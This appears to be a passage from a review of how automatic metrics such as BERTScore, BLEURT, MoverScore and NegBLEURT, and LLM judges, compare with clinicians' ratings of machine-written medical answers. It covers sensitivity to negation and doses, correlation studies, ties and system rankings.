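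The table lists these results beside the DEMETR ratios for similar changes. The percentages and ratios use different scales, so only figures of the same kind are comparable. A dash means that no such test appears to have been published for that change.

| Change | BERTScore in spine reports | Ratios in translated text |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | −6.6% | BERTScore 0.21, BLEURT-20 0.15 |
| Location in the body | −5.3% | – |
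| Medical term or proper name | −5.5% | BLEURT-20 0.20 |
| Dose or other number | – | BERTScore 0.044, BLEURT-20 0.05 |
| Degree of certainty | – | BLEURT-20 0.05 (a deleted adjective or adverb) |

The gaps include some of the errors that matter most to patients, such as giving a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg, or saying a lump "is" harmless when the reference says it "is probably" harmless. Results for translated text suggest that the wrong dose would barely change the BERTScore or BLEURT score. Deleting an adjective or adverb only roughly approximates a change in certainty, because the deleted word is often one like "closely" in "closely monitor", which doesn't express certainty.

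Drug names have had slightly more attention. *PlainQAFact* (2025) presents a metric for plain-language summaries of biomedical research and tests it on summaries in which terms have been replaced with others from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. The metric distinguished altered summaries from accurate ones with an AUC of 0.90, the best of the automatic metrics compared. The replacements cover medical terms in general, so the result doesn't show how well the metric detects the substitution of one drug for another.

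*RaTEScore* (2024) also tests paraphrase and reversal together, in radiology. It used a language model to rewrite 847 hospital reports twice, once with synonyms and once with the opposite meaning, and checked which version a metric scored higher. The design resembles Chen and Eger's, except that the reversed report is a free rewrite instead of a near-copy. *RadSEM* (2026) reuses these reports and adds others that get worse in steps, but its comparison leaves out BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT.

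Researchers who want to use a similarity metric on medical answers could test it on their own data by changing the dose, drug, side of the body or certainty in a sample of reference answers and measuring how far the score falls. For comparison, they would also need to score several correct answers to each question, each worded differently. If the scores of correct answers vary by more than the drop for a wrong dose, the metric cannot be used to find wrong doses.

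### Training a metric to recognise reversals

The poor results on negation come from particular encoders and training data, so the natural remedy is to change the training. NegBLEURT is the most direct attempt. Anschütz and colleagues took Wikipedia claims paired with false versions and kept only pairs with similar length and largely the same words, so that the negation would be the main difference. For online reviews, they wrote a program that finds the main verb and adds or removes a "not". They used a language model to generate the paraphrases, then trained the small BLEURT-Tiny checkpoint on these examples.

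The table compares NegBLEURT with BLEURT-20 using the DEMETR ratios.

| Damage to the translation | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 1.64 |

With NegBLEURT, a negation now lowers the score nearly as much as having no translation. But NegBLEURT's ratio of 1.64 for an unrelated sentence means that it rates an almost empty string well above unrelated text, which inflates its other ratios. Dividing each metric's ratios by its own ratio for an unrelated sentence gives 0.57 for negation with NegBLEURT and 0.19 with BLEURT-20, which is still a threefold improvement. For wrong numbers, the same calculation gives 0.05 and 0.06, so the apparent gain disappears, and training on negation does not seem to help with doses.

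NegBLEURT's scores also change much less than BLEURT-20's when words are shuffled. The reason may be its tiny base model more than its negation training, since Anschütz and colleagues found that NegBLEURT matched that base model on swapped, dropped and repeated words.

Performance depended heavily on the training examples. Without the Wikipedia claims, the ratio for negation fell from 0.93 to 0.35 and the ratio for antonyms from 0.38 to 0.10. Some of the false claims replace a word with its opposite, which probably helped the metric detect antonyms. Medical opposites such as "hypertension" and "hypotension", or "benign" and "malignant", may need their own training examples.

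Training on negation data may make a model worse at comparing medical sentences. Anschütz and colleagues also trained a general sentence encoder on their negation data, and its score on BIOSSES, a benchmark of similarity between biomedical sentences, fell from 80.4 to 64.5, although its average over ten similarity benchmarks fell by less than three points. This encoder is a different model from NegBLEURT, which nobody appears to have tested on medical answers.

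Saadany and colleagues tried a correction that needs no retraining. They looked up the unmatched words of the two texts in a dictionary that rates words from negative to positive, and multiplied the metric's score by 1 − *p*, where *p* is half the difference between the two ratings. If "happiness" were rated 0.7 and "anger" −0.7, *p* would be 0.7, and a BERTScore of 0.85 would fall to about 0.26. The correction brought some metrics closer to human ratings of sentiment. Medical answers would need a different dictionary, because words like "raises" and "lowers" are opposites, but neither is consistently positive or negative.

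Chen and Eger's entailment metrics deal with contradiction more generally. On their translation tests, these metrics beat the best standard metric not trained on human ratings by roughly 30 to 50%. But they matched human ratings of ordinary translations less well than standard metrics did, so Chen and Eger combined the two. The combinations were 15 to 30% more robust to errors than the standard metrics alone and agreed better with human ratings.

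The 60-token example shows why a combination can work. Suppose an entailment model gives the paraphrase a score of 1 and the reversed answer 0. Averaging these with the rescaled BERTScores of 0.59 and 0.93 gives the paraphrase 0.79 and the reversed answer 0.47, so the paraphrase correctly ranks higher.

An entailment model trained on pairs of single sentences may miss a contradiction in a medical answer, which often contains several pieces of advice. RaTEScore avoids some of this difficulty by comparing medical terms individually. According to *RadSight* (2026), it extracts the terms from both reports, matches them by their embeddings and applies a penalty when the negation differs. This works better for radiology reports, which mostly list findings as present or absent, than for advice about what a patient should do.

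Negation can also leave the meaning unchanged. "Do not stop taking the tablets" gives the same advice as "Keep taking the tablets", but a metric that has learned to penalise every unmatched "not" would score them as opposites. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested six metrics that check a summary against its source. One of them, UniEval, consistently failed on summaries rewritten with a negation that kept the meaning. NegBLEURT may have a similar problem, since most of its training pairs that differ by a "not" do contradict each other.

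An entailment model can detect a contradiction only if the reference answer covers the point. If the reference recommends ibuprofen without giving a dose, the model should label any dose in the answer being scored as neutral, whether it is safe or ten times too high.

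## Agreement with clinicians on single answers

Tests with edited sentences show which errors a metric can miss, but they don't measure how closely its scores follow clinicians' opinions of ordinary answers. Researchers have measured this by asking medical experts to rate machine-written answers and correlating the ratings with metric scores, answer by answer. BERTScore and BLEURT mostly reach correlations between zero and 0.4. LLM judges usually reach higher correlations, but not on every set of questions.

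### The largest comparison, in English and Chinese

Yim and colleagues collected 16,041 expert judgments of answers to patients' questions. Some of the questions are about wounds and skin problems, and these come with photographs and exist in both English and Chinese. Others come from LiveQA, which contains English questions that people sent to websites of the US National Institutes of Health, and MedDialog, which contains Chinese online consultations with doctors.

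| Question set | Questions | Answers to rate | Reference answers | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wounds | 93 | 279 | 279 | Two doctors (English), one medical graduate (Chinese) |
| Skin | 100 | 300 | 926 | Two dermatologists (English), one medical graduate (Chinese) |
| LiveQA | 40 | 233 | 62 | One rating per answer, from the organisers of a 2017 competition |
| MedDialog | 259 | 777 | 259 | One medical graduate |

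GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers for every set except LiveQA, whose answers came from systems in the 2017 competition.

The raters used different criteria. The doctors who rated the English wound and skin answers scored overall quality and separate qualities such as factual accuracy, and they could disagree with the references. The Chinese graduate, who had no residency training, rated whether an answer was factually consistent with the references, which is closer to what a similarity metric measures.

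The next table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the overall ratings in English and the consistency ratings in Chinese. Each figure is the mean of Kendall's τ, Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ. The figures for BERTScore and BLEURT-20 use the reference that gave the highest score. Averaging over the references instead changes no figure by more than 0.06.

| Method | Skin, English | LiveQA, English | Wounds, English | Skin, Chinese | MedDialog, Chinese | Wounds, Chinese |
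|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

BERTScore agrees with clinicians more closely than ROUGE-L does on all six sets, so matching embeddings improves on matching words. The LLM judges do clearly better than BERTScore on the wound data, but on the other sets BERTScore comes close to them or does slightly better.

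On LiveQA, BERTScore's correlation with clinicians (0.41) is about the same as GPT-4o's (0.39). With 233 answers, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.4 is about 0.29 to 0.50, so a gap of 0.02 is too small to show that either is better. LiveQA is also the fairest test of the two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, because neither wrote any of the answers. On the other sets, each wrote a third of the answers it graded.

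The top method on LiveQA depends on the statistic. By Spearman's ρ, BERTScore leads with 0.48, ahead of Gemini at 0.46 and GPT-4o at 0.40. By Kendall's τ, Gemini leads with 0.43, and BERTScore and GPT-4o both have 0.38. The LLM judges could choose from only three marks, which produced many ties and made their ρ and τ almost equal. For a metric with finely graded scores, ρ is usually well above τ. An average of the two statistics therefore reflects both a method's quality and the number of different marks it can give.

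BLEURT's correlation of 0.08 on LiveQA is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yim and colleagues don't explain the result, but the length of the answers may be part of the cause. The reference answer to a LiveQA question about cleaning ears with peroxide is about 140 words long, while one reference for a skin question only says to consider a plantar wart. BLEURT was trained on ratings of single sentences, and its length limit may have cut off some of the longer texts. If length is the problem, scoring the answers in shorter pieces should raise the correlation.

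### Ties and pairwise accuracy

BERTScore looks much worse on a second measure in the same study. Yim and colleagues compared systems in pairs and checked whether each method matched the human rating on which answer was better or whether the two were tied. For the metrics, a gap of less than 0.05 counted as a tie. On LiveQA, BERTScore matched the human rating for 29% of pairs and GPT-4o for 65%, although their correlations were about equal.

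A fixed tie threshold of 0.05 can't suit every metric. Raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, so a gap of 0.04 may be large, yet it would count as a tie. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.83 would widen the gap to 0.24, which counts as a win. This would change the metric's accuracy without changing how it ranks the answers.

However, the results suggest that BERTScore gave too few ties. For the writing style of the Chinese wound answers, BERTScore agreed with the rater on 4 of 279 pairs (1.4%), while Gemini agreed on 161. The rater most likely gave nearly every answer the same mark for style, which would make almost every pair a tie. Gemini would often have matched these ties because it had only three marks to choose from. BERTScore would also have done well here if it had produced many ties. The threshold seems to have had little effect, perhaps because the scores were on a larger scale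 when it was applied.

In either case, accuracy depends heavily on how often a method gives ties. On the Chinese skin questions, BERTScore and GPT-4o have similar correlations (0.39 and 0.38) but different accuracies (26% and 54%). A fairer comparison would leave out the pairs the human rater tied, or set a separate threshold for each metric on other data.

### Factual accuracy and writing style

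The English ratings also show which qualities the scores follow. The table gives the mean of the same three correlations for each quality.

| Quality | BERTScore | BLEURT-20 | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounds: factual accuracy | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Wounds: completeness | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Wounds: relevance | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Wounds: writing style | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Skin: factual accuracy | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
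| Skin: completeness | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Skin: relevance | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Skin: writing style | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

On the wound questions, both metrics followed writing style more closely than factual accuracy, while GPT-4o did the opposite. On the skin questions, both metrics followed accuracy more closely than style, and BLEURT did slightly better than GPT-4o on accuracy. The wound results would fit Google Research's caution that the ratings used to train BLEURT correlate with fluency, but the skin results would not. With about 300 answers in each set, differences of 0.05 may be due to chance.

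Even the better figures don't show that the metrics detect factual errors. Wrong answers are often also incomplete and off topic, so a metric that only detects irrelevance will still correlate with ratings of accuracy. To test whether a metric detects factual errors, researchers would need answers that are relevant and well written but false.

### Clinicians' answers scored as if a machine had written them

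Clinicians wrote three reference answers to each wound question, so Yim and colleagues could test how a metric scores an answer known to be good. They scored one reference against the other two, and GPT-4o's answer to the same question against all three.

| Method | Clinician, English | GPT-4o, English | Clinician, Chinese | GPT-4o, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.496 |
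| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 | 0.660 | 0.783 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 | 0.975 | 0.661 |

The experts found nearly all of the clinicians' answers acceptable and rated GPT-4o's lower, especially in Chinese. BERTScore shows no such difference. The GPT-4o judge ranks its own answers above the clinicians' in both languages.

The comparison slightly favours GPT-4o, because its answers had three references to match and the clinicians' had only two. If each answer's score came from its best match, the extra reference would have raised GPT-4o's scores a little. That might hide a small lead for the clinicians in English. But in Chinese the experts' ratings differ by 0.31, and a metric that tracked those ratings should reflect at least part of a gap that large.

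BERTScore's average of 0.663 also shows what score to expect for a good answer. Two clinicians who answer the same question correctly choose different words and mention different things, so their answers score well below 1 when compared with each other. The figure is specific to this test. It is well below the usual range for unrescaled scores with RoBERTa-large, so the researchers probably used another encoder or setting. Researchers with at least two reference answers per question could calculate a figure for their own study in the same way.

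### Patients' questions about rare diseases

A smaller study gives a similar result for BERTScore and a much better one for the judges. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, asked seven language models 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic disorders. Three specialists in these disorders rated all 175 responses for accuracy from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one. Their agreement was high (ICC = 0.852).

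The study had no reference answers written by clinicians. The researchers instead used GPT-4's responses, because they had the highest average rating, 4.77, and scored the other six models' 150 responses against them. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each method's scores and the average of the three specialists' ratings.

| Method | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.167 |
| METEOR | 0.240 |
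| ROUGE-L | 0.325 |
| BLEU | 0.361 |
| BERTScore | 0.406 |
| Four open-weight models as judges | 0.506 to 0.608 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.727 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.758 |

BERTScore is the best of the similarity measures, but its lead over BLEU is too small to be reliable with 150 responses. Every judge did better, including models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

The reference answers came from GPT-4, so BERTScore measured how much a response resembled GPT-4's and would penalise a correct response that took another approach. The GPT-4 judge compared the responses with text that GPT-4 itself had written. This probably explains only part of the judge's lead, because its correlation was still 0.66 or 0.69 without any reference (the article gives both figures). Errors in the references are unlikely to explain BERTScore's result, since the specialists rated nearly all the references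 as accurate.

Disagreement among the specialists explains even less. Random differences between raters limit the correlation that any metric can reach, and the limit is the square root of the ratings' reliability. For the average of three raters with a single-rater ICC of 0.852,

Reliability = (3 × 0.852) / (1 + 2 × 0.852) = 0.945

Highest possible correlation = √0.945 = 0.97

A perfect measure of accuracy could therefore have reached a correlation of about 0.97, and BERTScore reached 0.406. The limit would be lower for qualities that experts judge less consistently. At a reliability of 0.5, it would be 0.71, and a correlation of 0.41 would be more than half of that. The limit may be similarly low for ratings of whether an answer communicates risks, since the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study agreed poorly on them.

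### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one answer

The rare-disease ratings averaged about 3.1 on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a guess of 3.1 for every answer would typically be off by about 1.2 points. Using a score that correlates at *r* with the ratings to predict them multiplies this error by √(1 − *r*²). At *r* = 0.4 the factor is 0.92, so the typical error falls only to 1.1 points. With the GPT-4 judge it would fall to about 0.8.

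The table gives two more ways to read the correlations. The calculations assume that scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of ratings on a five-point scale.

| | Correlation of 0.4 | GPT-4 judge in the rare-disease study |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers put in the right order | 63% | 78% |
| Worst tenth of answers found among the lowest-scoring tenth | 27% | 53% |

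A score with a correlation of 0.4 does better than guessing, which would put 50% of pairs in the right order. A team with 1,000 answers and time to read 100 would find about 27 of the 100 worst by reading the lowest-scoring ones, compared with 10 in a random sample. It would miss the other 73, so a good score doesn't justify showing an answer to a patient before anyone has read it. With the GPT-4 judge's scores, the team would still miss nearly half of the worst answers.

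Papers sometimes report much higher correlations because they compare averages for whole systems. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.802 between BERTScore and the medical students' verdicts, but this was calculated across models, so it doesn't make the score of a single answer more trustworthy.

### Medical reasoning

Similarity metrics do no better on the reasoning behind an answer. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, chose 500 difficult exam questions from ten areas of medicine. Medical experts wrote the reasoning for each question as a list of steps, and twelve language models answered the questions and explained their reasoning. Ten medical professionals then rated each explanation by the share of the listed steps it contained.

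One question describes a man who develops a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia a week after entering hospital with a stroke. The reference reasoning has three steps: his temperature and blood results suggest a bacterial infection, its timing suggests he caught it in hospital, and the most common cause in such patients is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama 3.3 got the first two steps right but named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, so its explanation was rated 2/3.

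Such a case is hard to score with a similarity metric because the wrong explanation repeats the patient's symptoms and test results just as a correct one would. Zhou and colleagues suggest this repetition is one reason the metrics' scores fall in a narrow range. Average BERTScores for the twelve models ranged only from 0.554 to 0.630, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.453 to 0.759. The model with the highest average BERTScore, Med42-70B, had the lowest average from the experts.

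The table shows the range of Pearson correlations with the experts' ratings. The similarity metrics are BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT and BERTScore.

| Method | Pearson's r |
|---|---|
| Five similarity metrics | −0.17 to 0.45 |
| LLM judge without the reference steps | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| LLM judge with the reference steps | 0.68 to 0.87 |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed closely with the experts only when it had their list of steps. It then did almost the same task as the experts, marking each step as present or absent. The similarity metrics compared one whole text with another, without this advantage. To make the comparison fairer, researchers could score each reference step separately with BERTScore's recall and average the results. Nobody appears to have tried this on these data.

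In Yim and colleagues' study, removing the references also lowered GPT-4o's mean correlation as a judge, from 0.38 to 0.18 on the skin questions and from 0.38 to 0.24 on the wound questions, even though it still had the patients' photographs. Without references, it did worse than BERTScore with references on the skin questions and about as well on the wound questions. Much of the judge's advantage in these cases therefore depends on having an answer written by an expert.

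The experts rate an explanation by counting the correct steps it contains, so adding a false statement to a complete list does not lower the rating. A high correlation with such ratings shows that a method can detect expected content, but not that it can detect dangerous additions.

### Explanations of difficult clinical cases

The weakest correlations come from Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*. They gave language models exam-style questions with the correct option and asked them to explain why it was better than the other four. Reviewers recruited online, with a master's degree or doctorate in medicine or healthcare, rated the explanations for 30 questions, with three ratings for each. The table gives Pearson correlations for GPT-4's explanations. The G-Eval row is for the consistency rating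 from G-Eval, which uses a language model as the judge.

| Method | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| BERTScore | −0.06 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| BLEURT | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| G-Eval | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.34 |

These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 30 explanations. The 95% interval for BLEURT's correlation of 0.16 with correctness runs from about −0.21 to 0.49. The study therefore gives no evidence that the metrics work on such explanations, but it can't rule out the modest correlations found elsewhere.

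The test was also hard for any method because the explanations varied little in quality. All of them came from one strong model that already knew the right option, and their average ratings were 4.45 out of 5 for correctness and 4.61 for relevance. The reference explanations were also long, averaging 413 words, so BERTScore's token limit may have cut off the end of many of them. BLEURT would have cut off even more text.

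### Why the results differ between studies

The spread of quality among the answers probably matters most. Suppose a metric has a correlation of *r* with the ratings in one set of answers, and another set has a standard deviation of quality that is *u* times as large. If the metric is otherwise equally precise, its correlation in the second set will be

*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

With *r* = 0.41 and *u* = 0.5, *r*′ is 0.22. Halving the spread of quality would nearly halve the correlation without any change to the metric.

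This could explain why BERTScore does fairly well in the rare-disease study, where the six models' ratings had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.3 points. GPT-4's ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.25, and BERTScore's correlation would probably have been much lower if all the answers had been that good. LiveQA may be another favourable case if the 2017 systems gave many plainly off-topic answers, which current chatbots rarely do. Correlations measured on older or weaker systems may therefore be higher than they would be on the answers that hospitals want to check now.

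The effect of length is less clear. Yim and colleagues suggest that BERTScore and BLEURT did well on the Chinese skin questions and MedDialog because the answers there are short. A short answer has less room for correct content that the reference lacks, and a single wrong word affects the average more. But BERTScore had its highest English correlation on LiveQA, where answers can be long, and its lowest on wounds, where one of the references has only about 20 words. Length seems to harm BLEURT more than BERTScore, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one dataset.

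The effect of language can't be separated from the effect of the raters' instructions. In Chinese, the rater checked consistency with the references, which should suit a similarity metric. On the skin questions, ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-token sequences, had a mean correlation of 0.38 in Chinese and 0.16 in English, so BERTScore's 0.39 in Chinese is hardly better than ROUGE-2's result. On the wound questions, BERTScore did worse in Chinese than in English despite the more favourable instructions. One graduate supplied all the Chinese ratings, so that person's habits may also have influenced the results.

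A correlation from one study therefore may not hold for another hospital's chatbot. A team that wants to rely on a metric would need clinicians to rate a sample of its own chatbot's answers. The sample would need to be fairly large, because even with 100 answers, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.55.

### MoverScore

No published study appears to have compared MoverScore with clinicians' ratings of answers to medical questions. None of the four studies of answers and explanations described here includes it. The closest evidence comes from reports and notes that clinicians write for their own use.

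In *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, a nuclear medicine physician rated the summaries that four models wrote for 200 PET scan reports. A second physician rated 20 cases to check agreement. A review, *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, lists the Spearman correlations with these quality ratings: 0.42 for MoverScore, 0.412 for BLEU and 0.407 for BERTScore. MoverScore's optimal matching thus brought no noticeable gain over BLEU, which counts shared word sequences.

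*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) compared MoverScore with three human judgments of notes from doctors' consultations: how long the notes took to correct, how many incorrect statements they contained and how much they left out. The Pearson correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.62 in absolute value across the three judgments.

These results may not carry over to patients' questions. Two good summaries of a scan will share most of their content because both have to report what the scan showed, and the same is true of two notes on what a doctor and patient said in a consultation. Two good answers to a patient can differ much more. Even between kinds of clinical text, the figures vary widely. The same review lists a correlation of only 0.18 between BERTScore and the correctness of clinical summaries. Anyone who reports MoverScore for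 medical answers would first have to collect clinicians' ratings to know what the score means.

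## Ranking systems and the choice of reference answer

A metric that judges single answers poorly may still rank whole systems well. The best medical evidence supports this for BERTScore, but the result depended on the reference answer. When clinicians wrote the reference answers, BERTScore put 78% of pairs of systems in the same order as human raters. When the reference came from the patients' hospital notes instead, BERTScore tended to reverse the human raters' order. There is much less evidence on BLEURT and MoverScore.

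### Twenty-eight systems on 100 patient cases

The evidence comes from the hospitalization study by Soni and Demner-Fushman at the US National Library of Medicine. It covered 28 systems, of which 24 were entries in a 2025 research competition and four were simpler baselines built on the models Llama 4 and Mixtral. Each system received a patient's question and an excerpt from hospital notes, and had to reply in at most 75 words.

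The cases are partly artificial because the researchers took questions from a health forum, matched each one to the notes of a different patient with a similar history, and edited the question where its details conflicted with the notes.

Three medical students from a pool of 26 rated each of the 2,800 replies on three qualities: whether it answered the question, whether it used the evidence in the notes, and whether it used general medical knowledge. For the first quality, "yes" earned 2 points, "partially" 1 and "no" 0. Adding up the points gave the human ranking.

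The 28 systems form 378 pairs. Ignoring ties, BERTScore's τ of 0.56 for the first quality means that (1 + 0.56) / 2, or 78%, of the pairs were in the same order in both rankings. About 295 pairs were in the same order and about 83 were reversed. The table compares BERTScore with other metrics, including AlignScore, which uses a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, and SARI, an n-gram metric designed for simplified text.

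| Metric | Reference | τ | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.56 | 295 |
| ROUGE-1 | Clinician's answer | 0.44 | 272 |
| AlignScore | Clinician's answer | 0.39 | 263 |
| BLEU | Notes and question | −0.39 | 115 |
| SARI | Notes and question | −0.40 | 113 |

BERTScore leads ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, by 23 pairs of systems. With only 28 systems, the 95% confidence interval for a τ of 0.56 is roughly 0.35 to 0.71, so the lead is suggestive at best. The study did not include BLEURT or MoverScore.

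The test also suited BERTScore in two ways. The clinicians' answers averaged 73 words and the systems had a limit of 75, so no system could lose precision by writing at great length, as a chatbot without a limit might. The systems also varied widely in quality, which makes ranking easier. Their overall scores, which combined citation accuracy with similarity to the clinicians' answers, ranged from 24% to 48%.

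A reply can answer the question and still be wrong. One system told the relative of the 88-year-old woman that her antibiotics were a precaution against infection after her head injury, although the notes show that she had pneumonia. The students were instructed to judge the first quality only by whether the answer was full, direct and explicit, so a false explanation could meet all three criteria.

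### When the notes serve as the reference

To see whether researchers could do without clinician-written answers, Soni and Demner-Fushman also tried a cheaper reference, made by joining the patient's question to the sentences in the notes that annotators had labelled essential for answering it. With this reference, BERTScore's association with the human ranking for the first quality changed from positive to negative. The associations for BLEU and SARI were also negative, and each of these two metrics reversed the human order of more than 260 of the 378 pairs.

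The reversal makes sense because replies mostly got low ratings for rephrasing the notes without answering the question. In the antibiotics case, the notes cover the woman's pneumonia, treatment and improvement, but not whether the drugs were necessary, which is what her relative wanted to know. A reply that copies those sentences matches the notes almost perfectly but leaves the relative to work out the answer. Because the reference also contains the question, a reply can score even higher by repeating it.

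Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) introduced the dataset in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs*, and one of their baselines shows how strong this effect is. The program only copies the note sentences most similar to the question until it reaches the word limit. They compared it with three language models, each prompted in three ways.

| Method | BERTScore against clinicians' answers | BERTScore against notes and question |
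|---|---|---|
| Language models (nine versions) | 36.9 to 42.5 | 22.0 to 28.9 |
| Copying note sentences | 30.4 | 38.8 |

The copying program ranked last when scored against the clinicians' answers and first against the other reference, by a wide margin both times. Even against the clinicians' answers, however, it had the highest SARI score and came within 0.1 points of the highest BLEU score. Its low BERTScore may also be due as much to the clipped style of hospital notes as to its failure to answer the questions.

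The two references partly agree. Across 1,000 individual replies, the average of six metrics computed against the clinicians' answers correlated at τ = 0.36 with the same average computed against the notes. Some of that agreement probably comes from the cases, since an easy case can raise both scores, and that part would not help to rank systems that all answer the same cases.

The notes were a better reference for the second quality, use of the evidence. SARI against the notes reached a τ of 0.55 to 0.66, depending on how the researchers combined the students' ratings. A reply earned a "yes" for this quality if the notes supported at least one of its statements, and copying a sentence from the notes nearly guarantees that. The right reference therefore depends on which quality the researcher wants to measure, and no single ranking can represent all three.

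Clinician-written references do not guarantee a correct ranking either, since BERTScore could not separate GPT-4o from the higher-rated clinicians in Yim and colleagues' study.

### What the students' disagreement means

The students often disagreed about individual replies. Fleiss's κ was 0.347 for whether a reply answered the question, 0.222 for use of the evidence and 0.159 for use of medical knowledge. Many of the disagreements about whether a reply answered the question were between "yes" and "partially". When Soni and Demner-Fushman counted both as "yes", κ rose to 0.545.

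Such disagreement affects a ranking less than it affects a single rating, because each system's place depends on 300 ratings per quality. If one rating has a typical random error of 0.6 points on the scale from 0 to 2, the average of 300 independent ratings has a typical error of 0.6 / √300, or about 0.035 points.

The rankings were stable for the first quality. Soni and Demner-Fushman kept only one of the three ratings for each reply and ranked the systems again, using a statistical model called MACE that estimates how reliable each rater is. The new ranking ordered about 370 of the 378 pairs of systems the same way as the full one (τ = 0.96). This figure somewhat overstates the agreement, since the full ranking includes the ratings that were kept. Even so, the ranking based on one student's rating per reply was much closer to the full human ranking than BERTScore's was.

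That result weakens the argument that BERTScore saves time, at least when researchers use the references only once. At an hour per reference, writing the 100 references would take as long as about 1,500 ratings, enough to have one person rate 54 replies from each system. Soni and Demner-Fushman did not test a ranking based on so few replies, but it might well be better than BERTScore's.

The human ranking for medical knowledge was less certain. The simple sum of points and MACE produced rankings from the same ratings that agreed only at τ = 0.69, with about 59 pairs reversed. BERTScore's τ was 0.48 with one ranking and 0.55 with the other. We can hardly expect a metric to match a human ranking closely when that ranking changes this much depending on how the ratings are combined.

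Averaging also can't remove errors that the students share. A physician reviewed each student's first five ratings and corrected misunderstandings, but the students had never practised independently. If most of them missed the same clinical mistake, their ratings would agree but still be wrong. Practising clinicians might therefore have ranked the systems differently.

### Eighteen models answering in Arabic

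A second study, *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap*, found similar agreement for BERTScore and much higher agreement for an LLM judge. Eighteen language models answered 100 medical exam questions in Arabic, usually in one to four words, and two final-year medical students marked the 1,800 answers as correct or incorrect. Across the models, Spearman's ρ with the students' marks was 0.715 for BERTScore and 0.982 for the judge, GPT-5.2.

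The paper lists every model's scores, so pairs can be counted as in the hospitalization study. Of the 153 pairs of models, BERTScore puts 113 in the same order as the students did and 38 in the reverse order, and two are ties. Its τ is therefore about 0.49, close to the 0.56 for hospital questions. The judge reverses only five pairs.

Some of BERTScore's reversals are large. It ranks Mistral-Small, whose answers the students marked correct on 50% of questions, above Claude Opus 4.6, whose answers they marked correct on 87.5%. It also ranks Llama 3.3 70B, at 28%, above the medical model Meditron-3-70B, at 51%.

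BERTScore ranks models well mainly at the extremes of performance. The students' marks for the 18 models ranged from 6.5% to 87.5%, with four models above 70% and three below 15%. Among the 11 models in between, BERTScore orders 25 pairs correctly and reverses 29, with one tie, which is no better than guessing. The marks for these 11 models differ by up to 30 percentage points, enough to matter when choosing between them. The judge reverses four of the same 55 pairs.

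A good ranking does not guarantee accurate scores. The judge's ranking was excellent, but it marked every model more strictly than the students did, by 3 to 24 percentage points. A hospital that read its 26% for Mistral-Small as the share of correct answers would be off by nearly half. Both students also thought about 6% of the reference answers were wrong.

BERTScore did worse at comparing versions of one system, which developers often want to do. The researchers trained Mistral-Small further on Arabic exam questions, adjusting a different range of its 40 layers each time. They tested the versions on 940 short questions and on 100 conversations in which the model had to write the doctor's last reply. The table gives average BERTScores and the share of answers GPT-5.2 judged correct.

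| Layers adjusted | Short answers: BERTScore | Short answers: judged correct | Conversations: BERTScore | Conversations: judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 30.1% | 58.4 | 44% |
| 1–40 | 53.8 | 25.5% | 56.0 | 68% |
| 1–24 | 53.4 | 29.0% | 57.2 | 72% |
| 1–34 | 57.9 | 29.7% | 52.5 | 64% |
| 24–40 | 52.6 | 38.1% | 48.3 | 76% |
| 34–40 | 50.6 | 26.5% | 48.3 | 75% |

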